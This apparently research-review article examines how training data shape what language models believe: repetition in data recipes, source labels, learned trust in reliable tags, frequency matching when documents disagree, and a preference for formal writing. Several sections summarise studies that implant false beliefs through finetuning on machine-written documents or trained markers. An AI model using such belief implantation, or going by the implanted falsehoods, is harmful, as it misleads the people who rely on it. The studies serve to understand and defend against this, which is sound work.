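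The argument covers only arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining* coming out in 1977. Most lone claims in reference works are like this. Country capitals are arbitrary too, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get them wrong, because every capital appears repeatedly in training text. Post-training can also push errors below the bound by teaching a model to say that it doesn't know, though this makes the model less well calibrated.

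The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it does not cover an error like *dord*. Kalai and colleagues expect more false answers when the text contains errors.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a record from the item before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the rate to rise more slowly than the share because calibration also got worse.

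They then found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. In language models, repetition helped significantly in six of eight set-ups. It makes a model overconfident about the repeated examples, which leaves less probability for made-up statements. The repeated examples were all true in these experiments. If they had included a false entry like *dord*, the model would presumably have become overconfident about that too.

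### How prestige turns into repetition

Developers deliberately repeat some sources in training data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open collection of freely licensed text, comes with a recipe that repeats Wikipedia and its sister sites six times. They make up 8.6% of the mix, or 86.1 billion tokens. A longer training run goes through the entire mix twice, so the model trains on each Wikipedia article twelve times. The recipe repeats scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv just as often.

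A model may never see most of a respected source. The recipe gives the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a digitised collection of natural-history books and journals, a weight of 0.25, so about three quarters of it never reaches the model. The developers set the weights heuristically, drawing on tests in which they trained a small model on each source separately and scored it on standard tasks. A source does well if its text makes a model more capable, which is related to the text's accuracy but distinct from it.

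Other training recipes also favour trusted sources. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) sets a sampling weight of 8 for Wikipedia, books and academic papers. Web pages get 4, 1 or 0 depending on a score for educational quality, so a claim that appears only on a page weighted 0 is left out of training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training first on diverse text, then shifting towards high-quality sources, and gives Wikipedia as its example. If a model has less time to forget what it sees late in training, this order favours encyclopedias further.

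Quality filters give the same advantage to web pages that only read like reference works. A classifier scores each page on its text, so a clear explanatory article tends to score well even if it is copied or wrong. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that repeating the better-scoring pages more often worked better than just discarding the worst. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models trained four times on the same 570 billion tokens of high-scoring web text.

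*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that the best share of training data to give a small high-quality source falls as training gets longer, because extra repeats bring diminishing returns. Some developers avoid repeats altogether. Training in *OPEN-1B* (2026) covers 89% of each source and repeats no document. But the developers combined two filtered web collections without removing near-duplicates between them, so a page could still appear in two versions.

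Copies on other websites add to the number of times a claim appears in the training data. Deduplication software removes many of them, but a copy with a new introduction or a few changed words may get through. Developers now also have language models paraphrase source documents and mix the results with original web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examines this practice. Given O'Neill and colleagues' results, these paraphrases may help a model learn a claim more than verbatim copies would.

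Translations seem to help very little. In Gaber and colleagues' English–Arabic model with 360 million weights, an exposure in the other language had only 0.9% of the effect of one in the language of the question. With 7 billion weights, it had 5.9%.

The table below shows how many exposures one encyclopedia sentence might get. The first three rows follow from published training recipes. The last two add assumptions, for illustration, that three web copies survive deduplication and get the same twelve passes, and that a model then rephrases each of the four documents twice.

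| Treatment of the sentence | Exposures |
|---|---|
| Single partial pass, as in *OPEN-1B* | 0.89 on average |
| *The Common Pile v0.1*, shorter run | 6 |
| *The Common Pile v0.1*, longer run | 12 |
| Longer run, plus three web copies | 48 |
| The same, plus two rephrasings of each document | 144 |

Twelve exposures in two trillion tokens is one every 167 billion tokens, which is far too sparse if the learnability threshold is near 42 billion. With 144 exposures, the interval is about 14 billion tokens, and the count exceeds Liu and colleagues' cut-off of 108 documents. The encyclopedia's own weight doesn't give the sentence enough exposures, so copies have to supply the rest.

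### True and false lone claims

This process does not depend on whether the sentence is true. If an encyclopedia gives Mountweazel and a real but equally obscure photographer entries of the same length, a model gets the same number of exposures to each. After six or twelve exposures, a model of the sizes tested here will probably learn neither entry and answer with something more typical of photographers, but after a hundred or more it may well learn both.

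As with *dord*, a model that has only weakly learned *esquivalience* may be able to define the word when given it, but not to supply it when asked for a word that means shirking one's duties.

Surprising claims are harder for a model to learn, whether they are true or false. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier findings that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than knowledge they already have. A model trained on what people believed about fish in 1938 would presumably have learned slowly from Smith's letter, and just as slowly from a hoax about a living trilobite.

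True claims have one advantage, which is that later authors are more likely to state them independently. After other scientists caught and described more coelacanths, the claim appeared in many independent texts with different wording, which is close to ideal for learning. A false claim usually spreads only through copying. But many true claims are never repeated by a second author, and people copy some false claims widely and occasionally plant them for that purpose.

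A model can therefore learn an invented dictionary entry but not a true observation from an old natural-history journal. Under the Common Pile recipe, the observation has about a three-in-four chance of never reaching the model. For the model to learn the invented word, only a few websites need to reprint the dictionary in copies that survive deduplication.

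## Whether training teaches a model to believe reliable sources more

When developers repeat an encyclopedia twelve times in the training data, they are acting on their own trust in it. Training might also give the model something like trust of its own. If statements from one source consistently fit the rest of the corpus while statements from another consistently conflict with it, the model could come to absorb new statements from the first source more readily. This would help lone claims the most, since there is little evidence for them besides their source's record.

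The model would need some way to tell which source a text came from. The simplest is a *source label*, text that identifies a document's origin, such as a web address. Developers usually discard web addresses before pretraining, so researchers who want to study their effect have to add them back.

### Labels in pretraining

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates, universities and employers. Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model stored. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored about one bit per weight.

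The researchers then mixed junk biographies into the training text. An eighth of the text still consisted of useful biographies, which described people who appeared 100 times each. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The models stored up to 20 times less about the people in the useful biographies than before, despite seeing them just as often. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography cut the loss to a factor of two. By these ratios, a model with 100 million weights would store about 100 million bits without junk, as few as 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and markers.

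Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to Wikipedia's domain name and conclude that models can learn which domains are rich in knowledge without being told. But "useful" in this experiment meant frequent. The junk biographies were no less true than the others, and junk did no harm when it covered only 1,000 people, each of whom appeared many times. Marking the junk instead of the useful text also worked. The models learned which texts contained facts that would come up again, but nothing in the experiment could have taught them which texts were accurate.

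In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled real web text with its source. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put each document's domain name before its text and trained the model to predict only the text. They left the labels out for the last 10% because a model trained only on labelled text did badly without labels. After 160 billion tokens of this training, a model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained without labels needed 240 billion tokens to do as well.

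Perhaps the model had learned to take Wikipedia more seriously than a forum. To find out what the labels were contributing, Gao and colleagues tried several other kinds:

| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Domain name | 56.7% |
| Full web address | 56.8% |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7% |
| A topic written by another model | 56.6% |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2% |

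Each version was run only once, so differences of a tenth of a point aren't meaningful. But the random strings are informative because a string like "7dsjuj3a-olp0" has no reputation, and a model can't connect it with anything it has read about Wikipedia. It shows only that certain documents belong together.

This doesn't quite rule out reputation. Every Wikipedia article still carries the same string, so the model could learn during training that text with that string is worth learning, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did with a meaningless marker. Reputation is harder to use as an explanation for the topic labels, which worked about as well as domain names even though a label like "technology leader biography" covers both careful and careless articles. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model gives priority to useful sources or the labels just help it organise what it learns, without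 it learning which groups are good.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) labelled training documents with scores from a classifier that rates how educational a page is. The scores gave no benefit. Full web addresses did, and a model with 1.5 billion weights performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an unlabelled one did after 100 billion. If the addresses helped by signalling a source's reputation, an explicit quality score should have helped a great deal too, but adding it to the address wiped out the gain. The addresses raised test scores from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five worked examples, and made almost no difference without them. The study also failed to reproduce Gao and colleagues' result, possibly because it used different data, models and tests.

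A second study from the same group, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the quality scores had been too coarse. The dataset rounded them to whole numbers and kept only pages scoring three or more, which left three levels. When the scores kept their first decimal place, they sped up training about as much as addresses did. Detailed topic labels also helped, but coarse ones didn't. Even five blank tokens, which carry no information about the document, recovered part of the gain. Labels seem to help pretraining mainly by sorting documents finely, whether or not they sort them by quality.

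These studies measured general knowledge, not whether a model believes a statement more when its label names a more reliable source. Gao and colleagues came closest to testing this by putting web addresses before test questions. Their model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. So the model had learned what sort of text to expect at each address, but it could have learned this without storing the trivia site's facts any more firmly.

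### How a model can learn which tag to believe

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that ordinary training can change how readily a model absorbs later claims. In *implicit meta-learning*, a model comes to learn more from new texts that carry a certain marker, without any special training method.

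The experiment used 4,000 famous people, a random alias for each, and six simple questions about each of them, such as what they did and where they lived. It also used two *tags*, random strings of six characters that stood for two sources. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, so that "bkzmqa xyz Cleopatra" would mean that xyz is Cleopatra. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and finetuned it (trained it further) in two stages:

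1. In stage one, the model trained on definitions and, as separate documents, on questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers. If one defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted. One might define abc as Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.
2. In stage two, the model trained on new definitions only, with new aliases and new people. Some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, and there were no questions to show which were right.
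3. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model's answers reflected the new definitions more when those definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with fresh tags, aliases and groupings, so the difference can only have come from what the model learned about the tags in stage one. They describe the effects as small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life.

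By the end, the model could predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it relied on one kind more when answering. A test that only checked whether a model could complete a sentence from an encyclopedia would miss this difference.

However, the model still learned some of what the definitions tagged as unreliable stated, even though its own training data contradicted them. In stage one, it answered questions about aliases with false definitions slightly less accurately than questions about aliases with no definition.

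### When a reliable tag is sometimes wrong

Real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. They made a share α of the reliable tag's definitions correct and the same share of the unreliable tag's definitions wrong. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information and had no effect on the model. As α rose above 0.5, the model treated the two tags more differently.

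At α = 0.95, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones. This happened for aliases from stage one, where the model had also trained on answers that contradicted the false definitions. The source's good record in effect outweighed the evidence against its mistakes. The only evidence against *dord* in print was that other sources didn't mention it, so a model that had learned to trust Webster's in this way would have had even less to counter the false definition.

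The tag also had a clear effect only when the person's name came last in the definition, as in "xyz Cleopatra". When the name came before the alias, the model did poorly on questions about the alias regardless of the tag. This fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A dictionary's good reputation might therefore help a model define *esquivalience* but not supply the word from its definition.

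In Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion weights and grew with size. The researchers expected this, because the test works only if the model already knows who the people are. The effect also appeared in models from two other families, GPT-Neo and Llama 2, and weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles. The effect shrank with larger training batches and nearly vanished when one batch held the entire dataset.

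In stage two, the researchers also included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen before. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. They don't know why, and the anomaly disappeared when they merged the two stages. Stage one may have made the model rely less on both familiar tags, and much less on the unreliable one. If so, the model learned to distrust both tags to different degrees rather than to trust the reliable one, and it would believe an unfamiliar source more than one with a perfect record.

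### Two proposed mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first explanation involves the *gradient* of each example, which is the direction in which training on it would move the weights. Earlier theoretical work suggests that training in small batches tends to produce weights for which the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. In stage one, the gradients of a reliable definition and its questions are easy to align, because the definition is consistent with the answers. Training on a new definition with the same tag may then shift the model's answers to questions it hasn't trained on.

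There is some evidence for this. After stage one, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the gradients of definitions and their questions pointed in more similar directions when the definitions had the reliable tag. Larger batches, which should weaken this alignment, also weakened the effect, but that result is hard to interpret because they made the model worse at everything. A different measure, the distance between gradients, showed either no difference or the opposite pattern, which the researchers attributed to the reliable definitions having longer gradients.

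The other explanation is that the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different places, and learns in stage one to draw its answers from where the reliable ones are stored. New definitions with the reliable tag are stored there too, so the model uses them more. The two explanations are compatible, since the first concerns why training produces the effect and the second concerns how the weights implement it.

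To test for this kind of storage, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it answered questions about an alias. The classifier couldn't tell which tag had come with the alias's definition, or even whether the alias had been defined, so the model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. The classifier did succeed when the alias came before the tag in the definitions.

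If this holds more widely, a source's reputation could affect how firmly a model absorbs a claim even if the model had no way to tell where the claim came from. Unlike a reader who remembers that a fact came from a good encyclopedia, such a model could not stop believing the claim when its source issued a correction.

Neither mechanism depends on whether a claim is true. The model gave more weight to definitions with the reliable tag because they helped it predict other training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could gain the same weight if enough of the corpus agrees with them. Such a model would give more weight to a source that repeated popular errors than to one that corrected them.

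### Invented newspapers and real styles

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a much bigger effect when the labels looked like real sources. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the finetuning data also included unsourced descriptions, each matching one outlet's account. They then asked GPT-3 (175 billion weights) what the other 20 chatbots did.

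| Share of unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

TechNews was right three times out of four, so a model that simply reproduced the odds would have agreed with it 75% of the time. GPT-3 agreed with it 92% of the time. However, GPT-3 only had to choose between two descriptions it had learned, whereas a lone claim has no competing description. GPT-3 also only had to recall a chatbot's task. When Berglund and colleagues tested the harder task of behaving like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, the early results were inconclusive.

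Real documents often have no source label, but their style indicates a good deal about where they came from. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) wrote up false statements, such as that water is highly toxic, as Twitter posts, blog posts, news reports and research papers. They put these texts in the context of three models (ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca) and asked related questions. All three models gave fewer correct answers at each step from Twitter post to blog post to news report to research paper.

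They also trained Alpaca on 1,846 such texts. Its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 56.9% with a method that trains a small set of added weights, and to 67.5% when training could change all the weights. A single text in the context lowered it to 39.4%. These figures average over the four styles, so they don't show whether style affects what a model retains from training. The ranking from tweet to research paper is evidence only about how models use text in their context. The models may also have responded to more than authority, since a research paper has room for data, mechanisms and technical detail that won't fit in a tweet.

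### Forty thousand documents and no effect of credibility

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result suggests that a false claim should be easier to implant in a model if the training documents attribute it to respectable institutions. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) using *synthetic document finetuning*, which is further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

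To implant a claim, the researchers first write a detailed description of a world in which it is true. A language model then lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It writes thousands of them and revises each one for quality. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetune Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion weights, on the mixture. They implanted 24 false claims this way, one at a time, ranging from the conceivable (a golfer turned down a contract) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

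The method works well. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher figure when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. Most beliefs taught this way barely changed when the model was told that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense, or when another model pointed out contradictions in a debate. Models tended to abandon only the most absurd claims.

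To test the effect of credibility, Slocum and colleagues had a language model rewrite the finished documents with as few changes as possible. In one version, every person and institution was real, well known and credible. Another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed all names, affiliations and other marks of credibility. Llama came to believe the claims equally strongly in all three cases.

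Other properties of the documents did matter. The researchers took poor documents, some with obvious placeholders where names should be, and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the imagined world substantially strengthened belief, as did making them state the claim more directly. Making them more realistic had a much smaller effect.

A claim's prior plausibility also mattered. The probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. This roughly matches Bayes' rule, under which less likely claims need more evidence.

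Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens at an average of 500 tokens per document. Belief in the absurd claims kept increasing with more documents. For plausible claims, training once on many different documents worked about as well as training many times on a smaller set. For one absurd claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

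### Why the experiments disagree

Two differences between the experiments should have made Llama 3.3 70B more sensitive to credibility, which makes the disagreement more puzzling. Llama is 25 times the size of the Pythia model, and implicit meta-learning was stronger in larger models. Slocum and colleagues also typically used batches of eight documents, compared with 256 in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment, and the effect was stronger with smaller batches.

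A more likely explanation is that an institution's name inside a document doesn't reliably identify the document's source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags always came first, took only two forms, and perfectly predicted whether a definition was accurate. But anyone can put a famous university's name in a web page, and such names regularly appear in hoaxes, novels and advertisements. If text that mentions the university is hardly more accurate than other text, the name is like a tag with α near 0.5, which the Pythia model ignored. A web address is better evidence because the author can't choose it as freely.

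Slocum and colleagues also put the same artificial marker at the start of every synthetic document to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Judged by that marker alone, the credible and anonymous versions came from the same source.

Plain words can also have surprisingly little effect. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped stage one. The model linked an alias to a name more strongly after "is" than after "is not". But the choice between the two made no difference to its answers about the person's life, such as which country the person had lived in. Since even "is not" had only a partial effect, it isn't surprising that the name of a laboratory can have none.

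The number of documents may matter as well. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 100, and each report multiplies the odds by 50 if it comes from a good source and by 3 if it comes from a poor one. After one report, the claim has a probability of 33% if the source is good and 3% if it is poor. After ten independent reports, even poor sources bring it to 99.8%, so the quality of the source makes almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues' documents all came from one language model working from one description, so a careful reader would not treat them as independent reports, but in training each one counts separately. With 40,000 of them, a more credible source may not have made the model believe the claim any more strongly.

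This can't be the whole explanation, because belief did fall somewhat on some of the tests when the researchers replaced technical language with everyday wording. Those tests therefore still had room to show an effect. The everyday versions were often more generic too, so it is hard to say what caused the drop, but it is consistent with the result from Bian and colleagues' research papers. Models may respond to writing that sounds expert and not to the names of experts. If so, they would believe a lone claim in an encyclopedia somewhat more because of how it is written.

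For lone claims, the most important difference is the number of exposures. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, each stage-two definition was a single sentence that no other document supported, and the model trained on it ten times. That's close to the six or twelve exposures an encyclopedia article gets under the Common Pile recipe. Slocum and colleagues found that credibility hardly matters for a claim with thousands of supporting documents, which is far more support than a lone claim has.

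Finetuning may also be a poor guide to pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial datasets and suggest trying realistic data next. In pretraining, thousands of sources overlap, they are right about some things and wrong about others, and nothing else in the corpus confirms or contradicts much of what they state. Batches are also far larger, at around four million tokens for OLMo-7B, though each is still a tiny part of the corpus. It isn't clear whether implicit meta-learning depends on a batch's absolute size or on its share of the corpus.

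On the other hand, training data contains far more examples of a real source than of an artificial tag, which could make the effect stronger. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, finetuned Qwen3-8B to believe whatever a marker contained, using documents about thousands of false claims, each with its claim inside the marker at the start. On simple questions about claims it hadn't trained on, the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. They also added documents with true claims so that the marker wouldn't become a sign of falsehood, which is the sort of association that implicit meta-learning would produce.

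Their experiment differs from the encyclopedia case because the claim is in the context when the model answers and because the researchers did not vary its source's credibility. But it suggests that a model can learn a marker's meaning more thoroughly from more examples. Stage one of the Pythia experiment had about 1,000 definitions for each tag, whereas English Wikipedia has millions of articles.

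Sutradhar and Roger's results also raise doubt about whether synthetic document finetuning resembles ordinary learning. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false claim got worse in general at telling real things from invented ones. If Slocum and colleagues' Llama models became more credulous in the same way, that might explain why they accepted a claim whether it came from a famous laboratory or from nobody in particular.

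A cleaner test would be to pretrain a model on text that keeps its web addresses, make some addresses more accurate than others, and then add an invented fact under each. Showing each fact 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times would test whether the model is more likely to believe a claim it sees once if the address has been accurate, and how many repetitions it takes before the address's accuracy stops mattering.

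## What a model learns when its training documents disagree

Suppose an encyclopedia gives a painter's date of birth as 3 May 1871, while nineteen web pages give 5 May. Only one source supports the encyclopedia's date, although it isn't strictly a lone claim because other sources contradict it. Ordinary pretraining trains a model to predict the text of all twenty documents, without indicating which date is correct.

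### Why models reproduce frequencies

For each word, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Let p be the probability it gives to 3 May, and assume that it considers only these two dates. Its average penalty over the twenty documents is:

average penalty = −0.05 × ln p − 0.95 × ln(1 − p)

If the model gives the encyclopedia's answer a probability of p = 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At p = 0.95, which would amount to trusting the encyclopedia, the penalty is 2.85, because the model gives a low probability to the answer in nineteen documents out of twenty. At p = 0.01 it is 0.24. The minimum is 0.20, at p = 0.05, which is the encyclopedia's share of the documents. The best prediction gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the documents, which is called *frequency matching*.

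The answer a user sees also depends on how the system chooses from the probabilities. If it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, about five users in a hundred will get 3 May. If it always picks the most likely answer (*greedy decoding*), no one will get 3 May. Many systems fall in between, sharpening the probabilities before sampling. For example, squaring 5% and 95% and rescaling them to add up to 100% reduces the probability of 3 May to about 0.3%.

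Greedy decoding therefore works like an election in which the most common answer takes every seat. The encyclopedia can still win if developers repeat it often enough, or if its opponents disagree with one another:

| Training text | Encyclopedia's date | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia once, nineteen pages agree | 5% | 95% |
| Encyclopedia six times, nineteen pages agree | 24% | 76% |
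| Encyclopedia six times, nineteen pages spread over ten dates | 24% | 8% |
| Encyclopedia twenty times, nineteen pages agree | 51% | 49% |

The Common Pile recipe repeats Wikipedia six times. If nineteen other pages contradict a claim in Wikipedia, six copies aren't enough to outweigh them when they all agree on one alternative, but are easily enough when each page gives a different one.

This calculation assumes that the model can't identify which document it is predicting. If the opening words reveal that the text comes from the encyclopedia, the model can predict 3 May there and 5 May everywhere else, and its penalty falls almost to zero. So training pushes the model to keep both dates and to learn which kinds of text go with each.

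### Counts in real training data

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for the effect of frequency in a real corpus. They counted how many of the training documents for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, mentioned both the subject of a fact and each possible answer. In 38% of the model's mistakes, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For example, the model named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. Google appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, and Nokia in 1,744. When the right answer appeared in only about 1% of the documents mentioning the subject, the wrong answer was the more frequent one in 95% of mistakes.

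Some of that 95% is inevitable, because if the right answer is very rare, most plausible wrong answers will be more common. The counts also measure association rather than disagreement, since a document can mention Bell Labs and Google without stating that one owns the other. This makes the result more relevant to true lone claims, because even when no document contradicts a claim, a model can instead answer with a word that often appears near the subject. For example, Tim Mitchell was born in Detroit, but GPT-J answered London, which appeared with his name in 246 documents, compared with 19 for Detroit.

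Later work has tested whether frequency causes the preference. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts, then varied how much more often the training text linked one of those facts to one person than to the other. The fact was equally true of both, but the wider this gap, the more strongly three models favored the person linked to it more often. On the same scale, the preference rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2.

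Current models still tend to leave out the less common side of a disagreement. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, without search, on 1,094 questions to which the web gives two well-supported answers. For instance, Mother Teresa's date of birth appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions, only one to 45.3%, and neither to 2.4%, so it had usually learned at least one answer but often not that sources disagreed.

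Pan and colleagues then counted the documents behind each answer in a public web corpus. The number supporting the common answer was mainly associated with whether models knew the fact at all. The number supporting the rarer answer was associated with whether models gave both, and an increase of one standard deviation came with a 15-percentage-point rise in how often they did. These are only associations, because most developers don't disclose their training data. The benchmark is also easier than the encyclopedia example, since Pan and colleagues kept only questions with independent, authoritative support for both answers. Models would presumably do worse on a date with only one source.

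Reasoning before answering often helped, adding 14 points for GPT-5.6-Sol, but the two smallest Qwen3.5 models gave slightly fewer complete answers when they reasoned first. In two examples that Pan and colleagues examined, a reasoning model concluded that one answer was the consensus and dropped the other, which it had given without reasoning.

A model's weights may still hold an answer that the model doesn't give. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on biographies of invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as their university. Each model was compared with a copy trained on only one version. In GPT-2 XL, both copies' predictions grew steadily more certain through most of the network's 48 layers. From about layer 40, the predictions of the copy trained on both versions became less certain as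 the competing answer gained probability.

The researchers then took the internal activity of the copy that had seen one version and inserted it into a late layer of the other copy. This switched 21% to 67% of answers, depending on the model, to the version that had lost. For real disagreements, the range was 14% to 43%. In the invented cases, each version had one biography, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a claim remains when one biography supports it and nineteen contradict it.

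### Whether truth breaks a tie

Frequency matching predicts that a model will favor neither answer when a right one and a wrong one are equally common, though many people would expect the model to favor the right one. Krestnikov (2026) tested this with mathematics problems in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Each of 5,000 problems appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov calls these coherent errors.

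The usual test for a preference compares the probability of the right solution with that of one wrong solution. It favours the truth even when the model has no preference. Suppose half the training documents give the right solution and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that matched these frequencies would give 50% to the right solution and 5% to each wrong one, so the right solution would win every comparison.

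Krestnikov's measure adds the wrong solutions back together:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + total P of all possible errors)

A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50% here, however many forms the error can take. The two measures give very different impressions:

| Weights in the model | Pairwise test, random errors | Summed share, random errors | Summed share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
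| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The model with 86 million weights favored the right solution over random errors by 9 points above chance. The pairwise test overstates this preference, putting it at 37 points. A second corpus gave nearly the same share, 59.4%. The smaller models had low shares because the sum includes every wrong solution, and these models put a lot of probability on wrong solutions that never occurred in training. Their low shares therefore don't mean that they preferred errors.

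The truth had no advantage over a single false rule at any model size. Its shares are slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the 86-million-weight model scored 49.3%. The truth did have an advantage, 55.6% to 44.4%, over one false rule of a different design, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

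Another experiment shows how misleading the pairwise test can be. When Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two, choosing between them at random for each problem, pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, while the summed share went from 47.9% to 47.8%.

Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, gave similar results. The right solution's share of the probability was 54–57% against random errors and about 50% against a single false rule. Krestnikov then let the last digit of a number in the problem determine which error appeared, so that a model could learn which mistake to expect. The right solution's share fell to 43–45%. That solution still beat the error that the corpus used, by 65% to 35% in the model size reported in most detail. The remaining probability was spread over other errors. The training may therefore have made the models' arithmetic less certain rather than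 teaching them to favour the false system.

Models seem to favor answers they can predict, whether or not those answers are true. They prefer correct arithmetic to random mistakes because correct arithmetic follows a pattern. A painter's date of birth follows no pattern, so the true date should have no advantage over a false one that appears equally often. Krestnikov found something similar with Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no preference for the originals.

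Even a modest difference in frequency outweighed the other factors. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because a single rule produces only one wrong solution. Random errors had a much weaker effect. With four different errors for every right solution, the right one still had a 36% share, compared with the 20% that frequency matching predicts. If the four errors split the rest evenly, each would have 16%, and greedy decoding would return the right solution.

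### The advantage of formal writing

The right and wrong solutions in Krestnikov's experiments looked alike, but many documents differ in style, as an encyclopedia entry does from a forum post. When contradictory claims appear equally often, that difference can determine which one a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two contradictory sets of facts about each, covering date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. Five texts in one style gave one set, and five in another style gave the other. They trained Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on all the texts, then checked which version it assigned a higher probability when the facts were stated in short, plain sentences.

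| Preferred style | Other style | Share of contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |

This is also a pairwise test, but each person had only two versions, so splitting could not inflate the result. Newspapers still won 64.8% of contests against novels when the test sentences imitated a novel, so the preference was not just due to the test sentences resembling a newspaper. It varied with the kind of fact, with newspapers beating novels on 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. In the Pythia family, the preference grew with model size.

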